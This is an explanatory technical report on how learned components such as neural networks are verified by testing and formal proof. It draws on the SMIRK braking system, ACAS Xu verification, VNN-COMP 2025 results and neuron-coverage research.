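# Why testing remains the main way to verify learned components: model, integration and system levels, and the problem of scale

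## What a learned component is and what it means to verify one

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. Most are neural networks, which are large arithmetic functions with thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program tunes the parameters until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Learned components find pedestrians in camera images, transcribe speech and write chatbots' answers. They seldom work alone. A system that combines at least one of them with ordinary software, hardware or people, such as a car or a medical device, is called an AI-enabled system. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues, 2021) surveys 248 studies of how engineers build such systems, and starts from the same distinction between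 rules inferred from data and rules written as program code.

Verifying a component means checking that it meets its requirements. Specialists in formal methods reserve the word "verification" for mathematical proof, while engineers who work with safety standards use it for any such check, including tests. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) use both senses in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They list "testing and verification" as two separate sources of evidence, but call the images on which they test "verification data". This report uses the wider sense, because under the narrow one almost nobody could be said to verify learned components. "Formal verification" here means a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set.

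### What training takes away

SMIRK, the subject of that paper, is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues published it with a complete safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK is a useful example because it contains both kinds of software.

One part is ordinary code. It uses radar readings to calculate how many seconds remain before the car would hit the object ahead, and passes the object on for a closer check if the time is under four seconds. An engineer can verify this code by review, proof or testing. Review means comparing the code with the requirement. Proof means showing that the code computes the right time for every possible distance and speed. Testing means running it on cases at 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 seconds, because mistakes tend to occur near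 the threshold. All three methods require a specification, which is a precise statement of what the component must do for every input it may receive.

A trained image-recognition network with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters does the closer check. Reading its code is almost useless for verifying it, because the same code trained on other pictures would detect traffic cones. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a statement that anyone could check against a requirement.

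A learned component also lacks a precise specification. SMIRK's must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once a collision is less than four seconds away, but this requirement doesn't define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Nobody can write down which arrangements of 752 by 480 pixels show a pedestrian, and if somebody could, there would be little reason to train a network. Borg and colleagues therefore set percentage targets, including 93% accuracy within 80 metres and at most 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres. These percentages describe performance over a set of images, so they don't determine whether the network may miss a particular child on a particular road.

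Learned components are still reviewed, but the focus of review shifts from code towards data. The SMIRK team formally inspected two documents, the requirements and the plan for the training and test data, because the data now determine some of the behavior that code used to determine.

Some learned components don't have this problem. ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, takes a handful of numbers as input instead of an image, so people can state exactly what it should output in a given region of inputs. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, describes it as the popular benchmark for proofs about networks. The report also says that proof tools scale badly and often cannot express properties such as "this is a pedestrian".

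### One car, three levels of testing

Testers can test the braking car at three levels. At each level they need an input, a test oracle (the means of deciding whether the outcome is correct) and a verdict.

| Level | Under test | Input | Oracle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The pedestrian detector alone | One camera image | A label: a box around the pedestrian | Does the detector's box overlap the label enough? |
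| Integration | The detector with tracking and braking logic | A sequence of images and radar readings | A rule: brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Did the right command come, and in time? |
| System | The whole car, in simulated or real traffic | A scenario: road, pedestrian, speeds, directions | Events: braking, collision | Was the outcome safe? |

In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) instead divide the subject by stages of a product's life: the component, its integration and deployment, and the time after deployment. They found a good deal of research on the component and little on the later stages.

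For SMIRK's model-level test, engineers who had not helped build the detector ran it on 208,884 images. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes was at least half of their combined area. Within 80 metres, the detector reached 96.1%, above the required 93%. However, it produced 330 false positives, or 0.21% per image, which exceeded the limit of 0.1%. Roughly half of these were pyramids that the detector mistook for people. The rest were mostly children whose boxes fitted badly, which matters little for safety because the car should brake for a child on a collision course however well the box fits.

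The team then joined the detector to a second network, which rejects images unlike the training data. Borg and colleagues report the result with their model tests, but testing two joined networks is integration-level testing, and it revealed a trade-off that testing either network alone would not show. False positives within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, while missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. Both results stayed within the limits. The team also added a rule that once the second network rejects an object, the object stays rejected, whatever later images contain. This creates another hazard, because one wrong rejection of a real person would keep the brakes off for the rest of the encounter. Scores computed image by image cannot reveal this hazard.

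At the system level, the input is a situation rather than a picture, and the car's braking changes what the camera records next. Borg and colleagues tested at this level partly because Haq and colleagues had found that tests of the model alone miss many safety violations. They ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in every one, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In the worse of these, the person started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The written test case requires only that emergency braking begins, so all 25 runs passed. An oracle that required no collision would have passed only 23 of them.

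### Who decides what is correct, and when to stop

SMIRK's oracles take almost no effort to produce, because the simulator drew the pedestrian and holds the exact outline. With a real camera, a person has to label each image. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the general oracle problem: in most situations, testers have no reliable way of knowing the right answer beforehand. Two common techniques work around this. Metamorphic testing replaces the right answer with a relation between answers. For example, if a detector finds a pedestrian in an image, it should still find one after the tester dims the image slightly, and checking this requires no new label. Differential testing gives the same input to several models built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. A metamorphic test can only catch faults that violate the relation the tester chose, and differential testing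 misses any mistake that all the models share.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes technical systems from non-technical ones. In a technical system, a mathematical condition on input and output defines the correct answer. In a non-technical system, the inputs or outputs are sensory or linguistic, so somebody has to interpret them, and test results are less objective. He classifies language models as non-technical and self-driving vehicles as technical. But a single product, such as the braking car, seems able to belong to both categories, because deciding whether pixels show a pedestrian requires interpretation and deciding whether the car hit her does not. For such a product, the oracle becomes easier to state as testing moves from the model level to the system level, although each test becomes more expensive to run.

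The other gap is in measuring test adequacy, which is whether a set of tests is good enough to stop testing. For ordinary programs, testers often use coverage, such as the share of lines or branches that the tests execute. This measure is nearly uninformative for a neural network, because almost any image runs through the same lines of code. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate, but participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop still judged adequacy measures to be missing in 2025. The number of tests is also a poor measure of adequacy. SMIRK's 208,884 test images contain only three human figures from the simulator's catalogue: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker.

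The SMIRK team had a more principled stopping rule for its scenarios. It listed six properties of a scenario, such as the pedestrian's speed, distance and direction, and split each into a few ranges, which gives 2,430 combinations. It then chose 25 scenarios so that every pair of ranges from different properties occurs together at least once. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a justification for methods of this kind, which is that interactions of six or fewer factors account for most failures in ordinary software. But SMIRK's rule guarantees coverage only of interactions between two factors. The worse of its two collisions required a short distance, a pedestrian running towards the car and a high car speed together, a combination that the 25 scenarios were not guaranteed to include.

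### Refuting and proving

Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show that a program has faults but never that it has none. For ordinary programs, this was an argument for proof, which can cover all inputs at once.

Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for an automatic method of proof, argued in September 2026 that engineers cannot verify learned components by proof. They can model a traditional system as a set of states with transitions between them, and prove things about the model. But a neural network, he argues, has no structure that they can analyse in a meaningful way, so only experiment remains, and the behavioural properties of AI "can only be refuted". He also cites simulation experiments which found that AI driving agents can pass a difficult scenario and fail a simpler version of it. This undermines the usual way of saving effort when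 testing complex systems, which is to try the hardest cases and assume that a system that copes with those will cope with easier ones.

The claim is too strong if taken literally, because the proofs about ACAS Xu are proofs of behavioural properties of neural networks. A narrower claim is still serious: for large networks, and for properties that nobody can write as a formula, testing can show that the network misbehaves, but no one has a proof that it behaves correctly. Tests can also support a low failure *rate*, with a stated level of confidence, if testers draw many cases at random from the conditions of real use and few of them fail. The *Science of Safe AI* participants considered probabilistic guarantees more feasible than absolute ones for complex systems, but such guarantees depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice, and they can miss rare events. Sifakis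 is concerned with rare events, and his standard for safety-critical tasks is on the order of one failure per hundred million hours.

Lionel Briand, a software engineering researcher at the universities of Luxembourg and Ottawa, addressed much the same difficulty in a keynote at SSBSE (2022), a symposium on search-based software engineering. In the abstract of the talk, *Applications of Search-based Software Testing to Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Briand (2022) describes learned components as "having no specifications or source code". He gives a key role to search-based testing, which uses an optimisation algorithm to look for the inputs or scenarios most likely to cause a failure. The algorithm only has to run the component and score the result, so nobody needs to be able to read the parameters. Briand adds that achieving scalability takes other techniques as well. His position,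 in short, is that testing is the key mechanism for verifying learned components in practice and that scalability is the main challenge.

The SMIRK project fits the first half. Borg and colleagues used only tests because they judged testing to be substantially more mature than proof for networks like theirs. The evidence for the second half is weaker. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues summarise a review by Riccio and colleagues in which 70 studies were sorted by the testing problem they address. Of these, 13 dealt with oracles, 12 with adequacy, 10 with the cost of testing and 2 with the integration of models. Cost does not rank first in these counts, though they stop in 2019 and measure researchers' interest rather than engineers' difficulties.

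### What a round of testing costs

A simple account of cost helps to separate these difficulties:

*total cost = N × c × R × V + J*

N is the number of tests, c is the cost of running one test once, and R is the number of repetitions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the same input can produce different outcomes on different runs, so a single pass may be luck. V is the number of versions of the system that need testing. Retraining a network can change any of its outputs, whereas an engineer who changes one function in ordinary code can often argue that the rest behaves as before.

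J is the cost of judging the results, and how it grows depends on the level of testing. An image has to be labelled only once, and the label can be reused for every later version of the detector. But if a person has to judge each outcome afresh, J grows with N, R and V, just as the running cost does.

The product grows quickly even with modest figures. Suppose that one SMIRK scenario takes a minute to simulate, and that the team wants ten repetitions and tests twenty versions during development. Simulating all 2,430 combinations would then take 8,100 hours, or most of a year on one machine, while the 25 chosen scenarios would take about 83 hours. The smaller set is adequate only if testing pairs is enough. The formula can't be used to determine that, because choosing N already requires a judgement about adequacy.

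## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: how far mathematical proof reaches

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It uses measurements of one other aircraft, the intruder, to advise the drone whether and how sharply to turn. Its designers calculated a score for each possible turn in a great many situations and stored the scores in a table, which needs more memory than aircraft computers usually have. Researchers therefore trained prototype neural networks to reproduce the scores.

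There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

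Every input is a physical quantity with a unit, so a range of inputs describes a kind of encounter that a pilot would recognise. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published ten properties for these networks in *Reluplex*. The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Let X be the set of all inputs x that meet these conditions:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
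- the intruder lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly head-on
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more

The property is then:

*for all x in X: score of "clear of conflict" > lowest of the other four scores*

The property requires only that the network never advise "clear of conflict" in this region. This is a modest demand, because at these speeds the aircraft are less than a second from passing or colliding, and the advised turn doesn't have to be the right one.

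Testing cannot settle even this, because a tester who tried 100 values of each input would have to run ten billion tests and would still leave the gaps between the values untested. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that proof tools, called verifiers, look for an x in X that breaks the property and prove the property if they can show that no such x exists.

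### A proof by hand

Almost all the units in these networks are ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. A network with two of them is enough to show how the proofs work. The numbers here extend an illustration by Vorobyov and Ilyushin.

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It calculates

*a = x₁ + x₂*,  *b = x₁ − x₂*,  *z = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)*

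and the task is to prove that the output z never exceeds 2.5.

Interval bound propagation is the method that takes the least computation. It carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network layer by layer. The sums a and b each lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU units, both values lie between 0 and 2, so z lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method doesn't account for a and b depending on the same inputs. They can't both reach 2 at once, since a reaches it only if x₂ is 1 and b only if x₂ is −1.

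A better method, CROWN, keeps track of that dependence by replacing each ReLU unit with straight lines above and below it. For a value y between −2 and 2, the line y/2 + 1 is never below ReLU(y). Substituting it for both units gives

*z ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3*

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. That would prove that z stays below 3.5, but not that it stays below 2.5.

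The remaining error comes from the straight lines, and a verifier can remove it by splitting the inputs into cases. If a is negative, its unit outputs zero, so z is at most 2. If neither a nor b is negative, z equals a + b, which is 2x₁ and so at most 2. If only b is negative, z equals a, which is also at most 2. These cases cover every input, so z never exceeds 2 and the property holds.

In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier calculates bounds, splits the problem in two wherever the bounds are too loose to settle it, and repeats until it has settled every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. Given unlimited time, it always reaches an answer. Calculating bounds without splitting is faster but may not give an answer.

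### Why the worst case is exponential

Each ReLU unit whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than any computer could work through. In practice, the bounds show that many units' inputs are always positive or always negative over the region, and those units need no separate cases.

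Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, so this difficulty is not specific to one algorithm. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a network. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a logical formula. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time on the worst cases, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast one exists. Networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs are at least as hard to check, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin.

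Networks that engineers build can be easier to verify than the worst case, and the history of ACAS Xu is the best evidence of that. The Reluplex verifier extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to postpone splitting ReLU units until necessary. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The organisers of the 2025 competition limited each check to 116 seconds. Three tools from separate teams completed all 186 checks and agreed on the totals of 139 proved and 47 refuted. One of the three, nnenum, ran without a graphics processor, so faster graphics chips cannot explain the whole improvement.

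At no more than 116 seconds per check, the full set takes at most six hours, so a team that retrains an ACAS Xu network can repeat it overnight. The checks don't need repeated runs, and there is almost nothing to judge, because the property itself is the oracle. The 47 refutations are also useful because each comes with a specific encounter in which the network breaks the written rule, which is what a tester would have been looking for. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example in MathWorks' 2026 engineering software, takes users through such checks step by step.

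### What the 2025 competition proved and got wrong

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between verifiers. Organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, eight teams entered and seven finished. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each of which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and the extended track had 9. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and zero for no answer, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

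The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the straight-line bounds and case splitting described above. In the regular track it proved 1,493 properties and refuted 1,082, out of about 2,700 instances. That 95% success rate makes the field look stronger than it is, because 1,080 of the instances came from a single benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. All 124 instances it failed to solve came from image-classification benchmarks. The developers of α,β-CROWN also proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks, so its margin over other tools deserves less weight than the agreement on ACAS Xu.

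Several tools gave wrong answers, and the number depends on the scoring rule. The organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and not on another, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. They had not seen this in earlier competitions, and they published two sets of results. Under strict scoring, a counterexample counted only if it broke the property when the organisers ran it again. Under tolerant scoring, it also counted if it came within a millionth of doing so.

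| Tool | Wrong answers, strict scoring | Wrong answers, tolerant scoring |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

These counts cover the regular track and include claims of a failure without a usable counterexample. They depend heavily on SobolBox, which is really a tester: it samples inputs systematically, refines the most extreme results, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. On the benchmark with 1,080 instances, 403 of its answers were wrong under tolerant scoring, against 21 under strict scoring. This suggests that most of the failures it missed were marginal, but sampling still missed hundreds of them in networks with only 30 inputs.

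One benchmark allows a more direct check, because its designers planted a well-hidden counterexample in each of its 50 instances. The winner found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly reported 12 properties as proved, and CORA found none and wrongly reported 18 as proved. The tools got credit for these 30 false proofs under strict scoring, so the tolerant figures are more accurate here.

For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The table therefore probably understates the errors. A verifier is a large program with faults of its own, and its developers look for them by testing it on problems with known answers. To remedy this, Kaulen and colleagues set a longer-term goal of requiring tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check.

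### Rounding errors

Even a flawless verifier may prove a property that does not hold for the program the aircraft or car runs, because most verifiers treat networks as functions of real numbers with unlimited precision, while the program rounds after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. With exact arithmetic, the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x rises, but in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it can. It equals 0.9375 when x is 15, and about 0.93749994 when x is 15.00000286.

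Rounding errors in the eighth decimal place can build up over the many operations a network performs. Manino and colleagues cite work showing that the resulting differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce. Some verifiers allow for rounding by widening their bounds, as PyRAT's developers say theirs does. This helps, but the result also depends on the order of the operations, which the file formats used to exchange networks don't fix.

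The thorough solution is to prove properties of the program that will actually run. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight verifiers for C programs on 912 examples with known answers, ranging from single functions to complete networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers got 11% of the examples right and 3% wrong, and gave no answer for the rest. The ACAS Xu proofs are therefore fast partly because they leave out the program's arithmetic.

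### Why the number of parameters misleads

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its benchmark had 18 instances, and α,β-CROWN solved them all, proving 17 properties and refuting one. It did much worse on vision transformers, an image-recognition design related to language models, although these had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. It proved 125 of 200 properties and left 75 undecided. Figures from other benchmarks in the competition show just as little connection between size and difficulty:

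| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

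These rates are not strictly comparable. The team that proposed the transformer benchmark kept only difficult images, removing those for which an attack found a counterexample or a simple method found a proof. It filtered the CIFAR-100 images in a similar way. VGG16's 18 instances are too few to support a general claim about networks of that size.

The table nevertheless fits the account of branch and bound. The difficulty depends on how many units could be either positive or negative over the region, and on how badly straight lines approximate the rest of the network. A verifier can cut a region with two inputs into squares small enough that few such units remain in each, but cutting each of 3,072 inputs in half would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Changing one pixel of a VGG16 image, by contrast, leaves much of the network's early calculation untouched. Lattice networks are also easier to verify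 than their parameter count implies, because most of their parameters are zero.

Architecture matters because a transformer multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, and linear functions approximate such products poorly. The competition's transformers were already heavily simplified, with two or three layers, while practical models have many more. They labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

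Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that bound propagation weakens as the permitted change to an image grows, because more units become uncertain and the straight lines fit less well. The shape of the permitted region also matters. If it is a ball in n dimensions, a method that encloses it in a box must also cover the box's corners, which are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For an image with 3,072 inputs, √n is about 55.

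Chiu and colleagues reduced this waste by giving the verifier a closer description of the shape. On five networks for small images, their method raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin addressed the memory limit of a single graphics processor by splitting the calculation between two. One way of splitting it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes but severely loosened the bounds in deeper networks. Another left the bounds unchanged and saved 34 to 39% of peak memory on wide networks, which allowed them to complete a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 classifiers. Further savings of this kind would let verifiers load larger networks, but capacity grows only in proportion to the number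 of processors, while the worst-case number of cases doubles with each uncertain unit.

These 2026 results and the pace of improvement since *Reluplex* suggest that the 2025 figures are not an upper limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the next contest, in Lisbon, as a comparison of tools by scalability and speed. Still, Manino and colleagues put the practical limit at a few million units, and only for favourable properties.

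### What a proof about an image covers

For image classifiers, the property is nearly always local robustness. If an image x₀ has the correct label c, the network must give the label c to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small amount ε. For the vision transformers, ε was 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

Such a proof covers an astronomical number of images, but they all look the same to a person. It doesn't cover a photograph of the same object taken from a metre to the left, or any other image in the test set. The label c also comes from the same human labelling that ordinary tests use. Proving local robustness therefore extends each test from a point to a small region around it. Testers still have to decide which images to test and how many are enough.

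The same gap is clearer in language. In the benchmark of 1,080 instances, the task is to recognise certain sentences, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. Its designers took each sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and converted them all to lists of 30 numbers with the help of a language model. They then drew the smallest box containing those lists and asked whether a small classifier recognises everything inside it. The winner proved this for 433 boxes and refuted it for 647. Both kinds of result are hard to interpret, because a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also don't check the language model's conversion, although the language model is by far the larger learned component.

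For networks that take camera images, some researchers attach a second network that generates the images from a few meaningful variables. One competition benchmark does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The inputs become the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its angle and two numbers that vary the surroundings, so an engineer can write a property about positions on a taxiway instead of pixels. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 instances. The proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, so testing is still needed to check whether real taxiways look like those images.

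### Proofs about a whole system

The ACAS Xu properties concern a single piece of advice, whereas the system is meant to keep two aircraft apart over many seconds. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a companion competition that deals with this harder problem. Four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, each joining a network to equations for the machine it controls. A tool starts with a set of possible situations, calculates every command the network could give and every situation that could follow, and then repeats the process from there. If none of the situations it reaches is unsafe, the result is a proof about the whole system, whose behaviour testers can only sample.

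One benchmark is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. This matters much more to a passenger than the ordering of five scores. Another benchmark is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the task is to prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds.

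Proof at this level can cover cases that simulation misses. Each of SMIRK's simulated scenarios used one exact speed, so the tests would have missed a collision that happens only between two tested speeds. A successful proof about the cruise controller covers every starting speed and position in the stated ranges. However, those ranges are narrow, with the following car starting at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second. The controller also receives exact distances and speeds instead of camera images.

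In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed the same arrangement for AI systems in general. Developers would supply a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model. The proof might limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. The proposal is appealing because it offers assurance before deployment about situations that no tester has thought of.

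The proof does not establish that the world model or the specification is correct. In the VerticalCAS model, the intruder flies straight at a constant height and the drone keeps a constant horizontal speed. If a real intruder climbs, the proof no longer applies. The cruise controller's model includes two cars and a formula for air drag, but not rain. A specification can be just as incomplete. For example, a network could satisfy the head-on property for ACAS Xu by always advising a left turn.

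Supporters of proof can reasonably reply that, for machines whose physics engineers understand, the model doesn't have to be exact if it includes a margin for error. One of the 12 benchmarks models a simple vehicle with an unknown disturbance of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration, and a proof must hold for every disturbance within that limit. Modellers could let the intruder climb and turn in the same way. Each addition gives the verifier more situations to cover, which loosens the bounds and brings back the problem of scale. Engineers also have to measure real vehicles to show that the disturbance stays within the limit. Such measurements are routine for an aircraft's motion. Nobody has equations with a defensible margin for the behaviour of pedestrians or of people talking to a chatbot, so developers of systems that interact with them rely on tests and on statistics from operation.

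## Image-recognition networks: testing a model on its own

A proof of local robustness starts from an image that somebody has already chosen and labelled. For networks that take camera images, choosing and labelling is most of the work of model-level testing. The amount of work depends on whether the images come from a camera or from a simulator, which supplies the labels itself.

### A search for 27 errors

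IEE, a Luxembourg company that works for the car industry, was developing a system that checks whether drivers are watching the road. If they aren't, it warns them or takes control of the car. The system relies on a network that receives a picture of the driver's face and outputs the positions of 27 key points, such as those around the eyes and mouth. In *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020) tested this network with IEE's simulator, which draws faces from three-dimensional models. IEE's engineers had marked the key points on each model by hand, so the simulator can calculate where they lie in any picture it draws.

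The error for one key point is the distance between its predicted and true positions, divided by the height or width of the face, whichever is larger. IEE regards an error above 0.05 as severe. On an ordinary test set of 2,738 simulated faces, the average error was 0.018, which is below that threshold, but a low average can include a severe error at one point. If 26 points had an error of 0.01 and the last had an error of 0.2, the average would be about 0.017.

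Ul Haq and colleagues therefore gave each key point its own objective, which was to find at least one picture in which the network misplaces that point severely. They pursued all 27 objectives in a single search, because some points might be impossible to misplace and a separate search for each of those would waste its whole time budget. The search repeats the following loop:

1. The search program chooses settings for 27 pictures, at random in the first round. Each setting consists of three angles for the head, between −30 and +30 degrees, and one of ten face models.
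2. The simulator draws the pictures, at about six seconds each, and records the true positions of the key points.
3. The network predicts the positions.
4. A scoring program calculates the error for every key point. For each point with a severe error, it stores the picture with the largest error so far in an archive.
5. The search program crosses the achieved objectives off its list and keeps the settings that came closest to achieving the others. It makes new settings by mixing pairs of old ones and changing them slightly at random, and the loop returns to step 2.

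The search stops after two hours or when it has achieved all 27 objectives, and the archive becomes the test suite. Ul Haq and colleagues ran each search method 20 times. On average, their searches found severe errors for more than 93% of the key points, or about 25 of the 27, while a purely random search found them for 41%, or about 11. Some runs achieved every objective. Five runs of the best version used 3,854 pictures, or about 770 per run, which is less than a third of the size of the test set on which the network had looked accurate.

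### Why a misplaced point may not be a failure

The 93% is the share of objectives for which the search found at least one bad picture, however many good ones it passed over, so it is not a failure rate. Ul Haq and colleagues use the percentages only to compare search methods. They consider many of the errors unavoidable. If a shadow covers the corner of the mouth, for example, the prediction is still checked against the corner's position in the simulator and counted as wrong, even though the picture may not contain the information any detector would need. They judge that retraining or other measures could deal with many of the remaining errors.

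A gaze-detection system can cope with a hidden point by ignoring predictions for shadowed areas and relying on other points. A severe model error therefore doesn't always cause a system failure, and only higher-level tests can show when it does.

To make the errors useful to engineers, Ul Haq and colleagues trained a decision tree for each key point to predict the size of the error from the picture's settings. For one point on the mouth of one of the ten faces, the average error was 0.04 when the head's pitch was below about 18 degrees. The average was 0.71 when the pitch was above that and the head was also tilted more than 22 degrees to one side and turned between 17 and 19 degrees. The researchers then redrew a picture from this second range with the light moved, and confirmed that a shadow had caused the error. Such rules partly make up for the missing specification, because they give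 engineers measurable conditions for when to trust the network.

Other errors came from the training data. One of the worst-predicted key points was visible in only 79% of the training pictures, while its mirror image on the other side of the face was visible in 84%. In response to the tests, IEE added more varied faces to the training data and doubled the number of hidden layers in the network.

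The tests also revealed a fault in the oracle. The skin texture in the simulator's face models was misaligned with the underlying mesh, so some of the "true" positions were wrong. The engineers could correct the simulator and redraw every picture, which is much easier than relabelling photographs. Wrong answer keys are also a problem in benchmarks for language models.

The study covers only one company's network, and every face in it came from a simulator, so it doesn't show how the network performs on real drivers.

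### Neuron coverage

Labelling becomes a burden again when the inputs are photographs. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs in more than 20,000 categories, which took more than 49,000 workers about nine years to label. Few testers need that many labels, but they do need to know when they have enough. Measures of test adequacy are meant to help them judge this.

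Pei and colleagues proposed such a measure, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). A unit of the network, or neuron, counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold *t*. For a set of tests T,

*neuron coverage of T = (units whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (all units)*

The idea comes from ordinary software, where a line of code that no test has executed may contain an unseen fault. Similarly, a unit that no test has activated may contribute to unobserved behaviour. Pei and colleagues reported that the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks. They used the share of units activated to guide a program that generates images on which several networks disagree.

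Researchers soon proposed finer versions. One divides the range of outputs that each unit produced during training into, say, 1,000 sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another counts only outputs outside that range. "Surprise" measures record how far the network's internal activity on a test differs from its activity on the training data.

Feng and colleagues found that the simpler measures saturate almost immediately. On an MNIST network with 258 units and a threshold of zero, a single image covered every unit. With a threshold of 0.75, 22 images reached the maximum coverage of 84%, and the other 9,978 added no coverage. The version with 1,000 sections took 8,814 images to reach its maximum, but ordering the images by this measure took more than nine hours, even though the network is tiny by current standards.

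A more important question is whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) first had to define a fault in a network. Counting wrong answers would be misleading, because a hundred of them may have the same cause. They therefore grouped each network's misclassified images by similar content and similar mistakes, and counted each group as one fault. A network that misclassified 1,215 of the MNIST test images had 85 faults by this count.

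They checked the method by retraining two networks on part of a cluster. The retrained networks correctly labelled 67% and 69% of the held-out images from the same cluster, compared with 28% and 30% of images from other clusters. The clusters seem to reflect distinct causes, though with considerable overlap.

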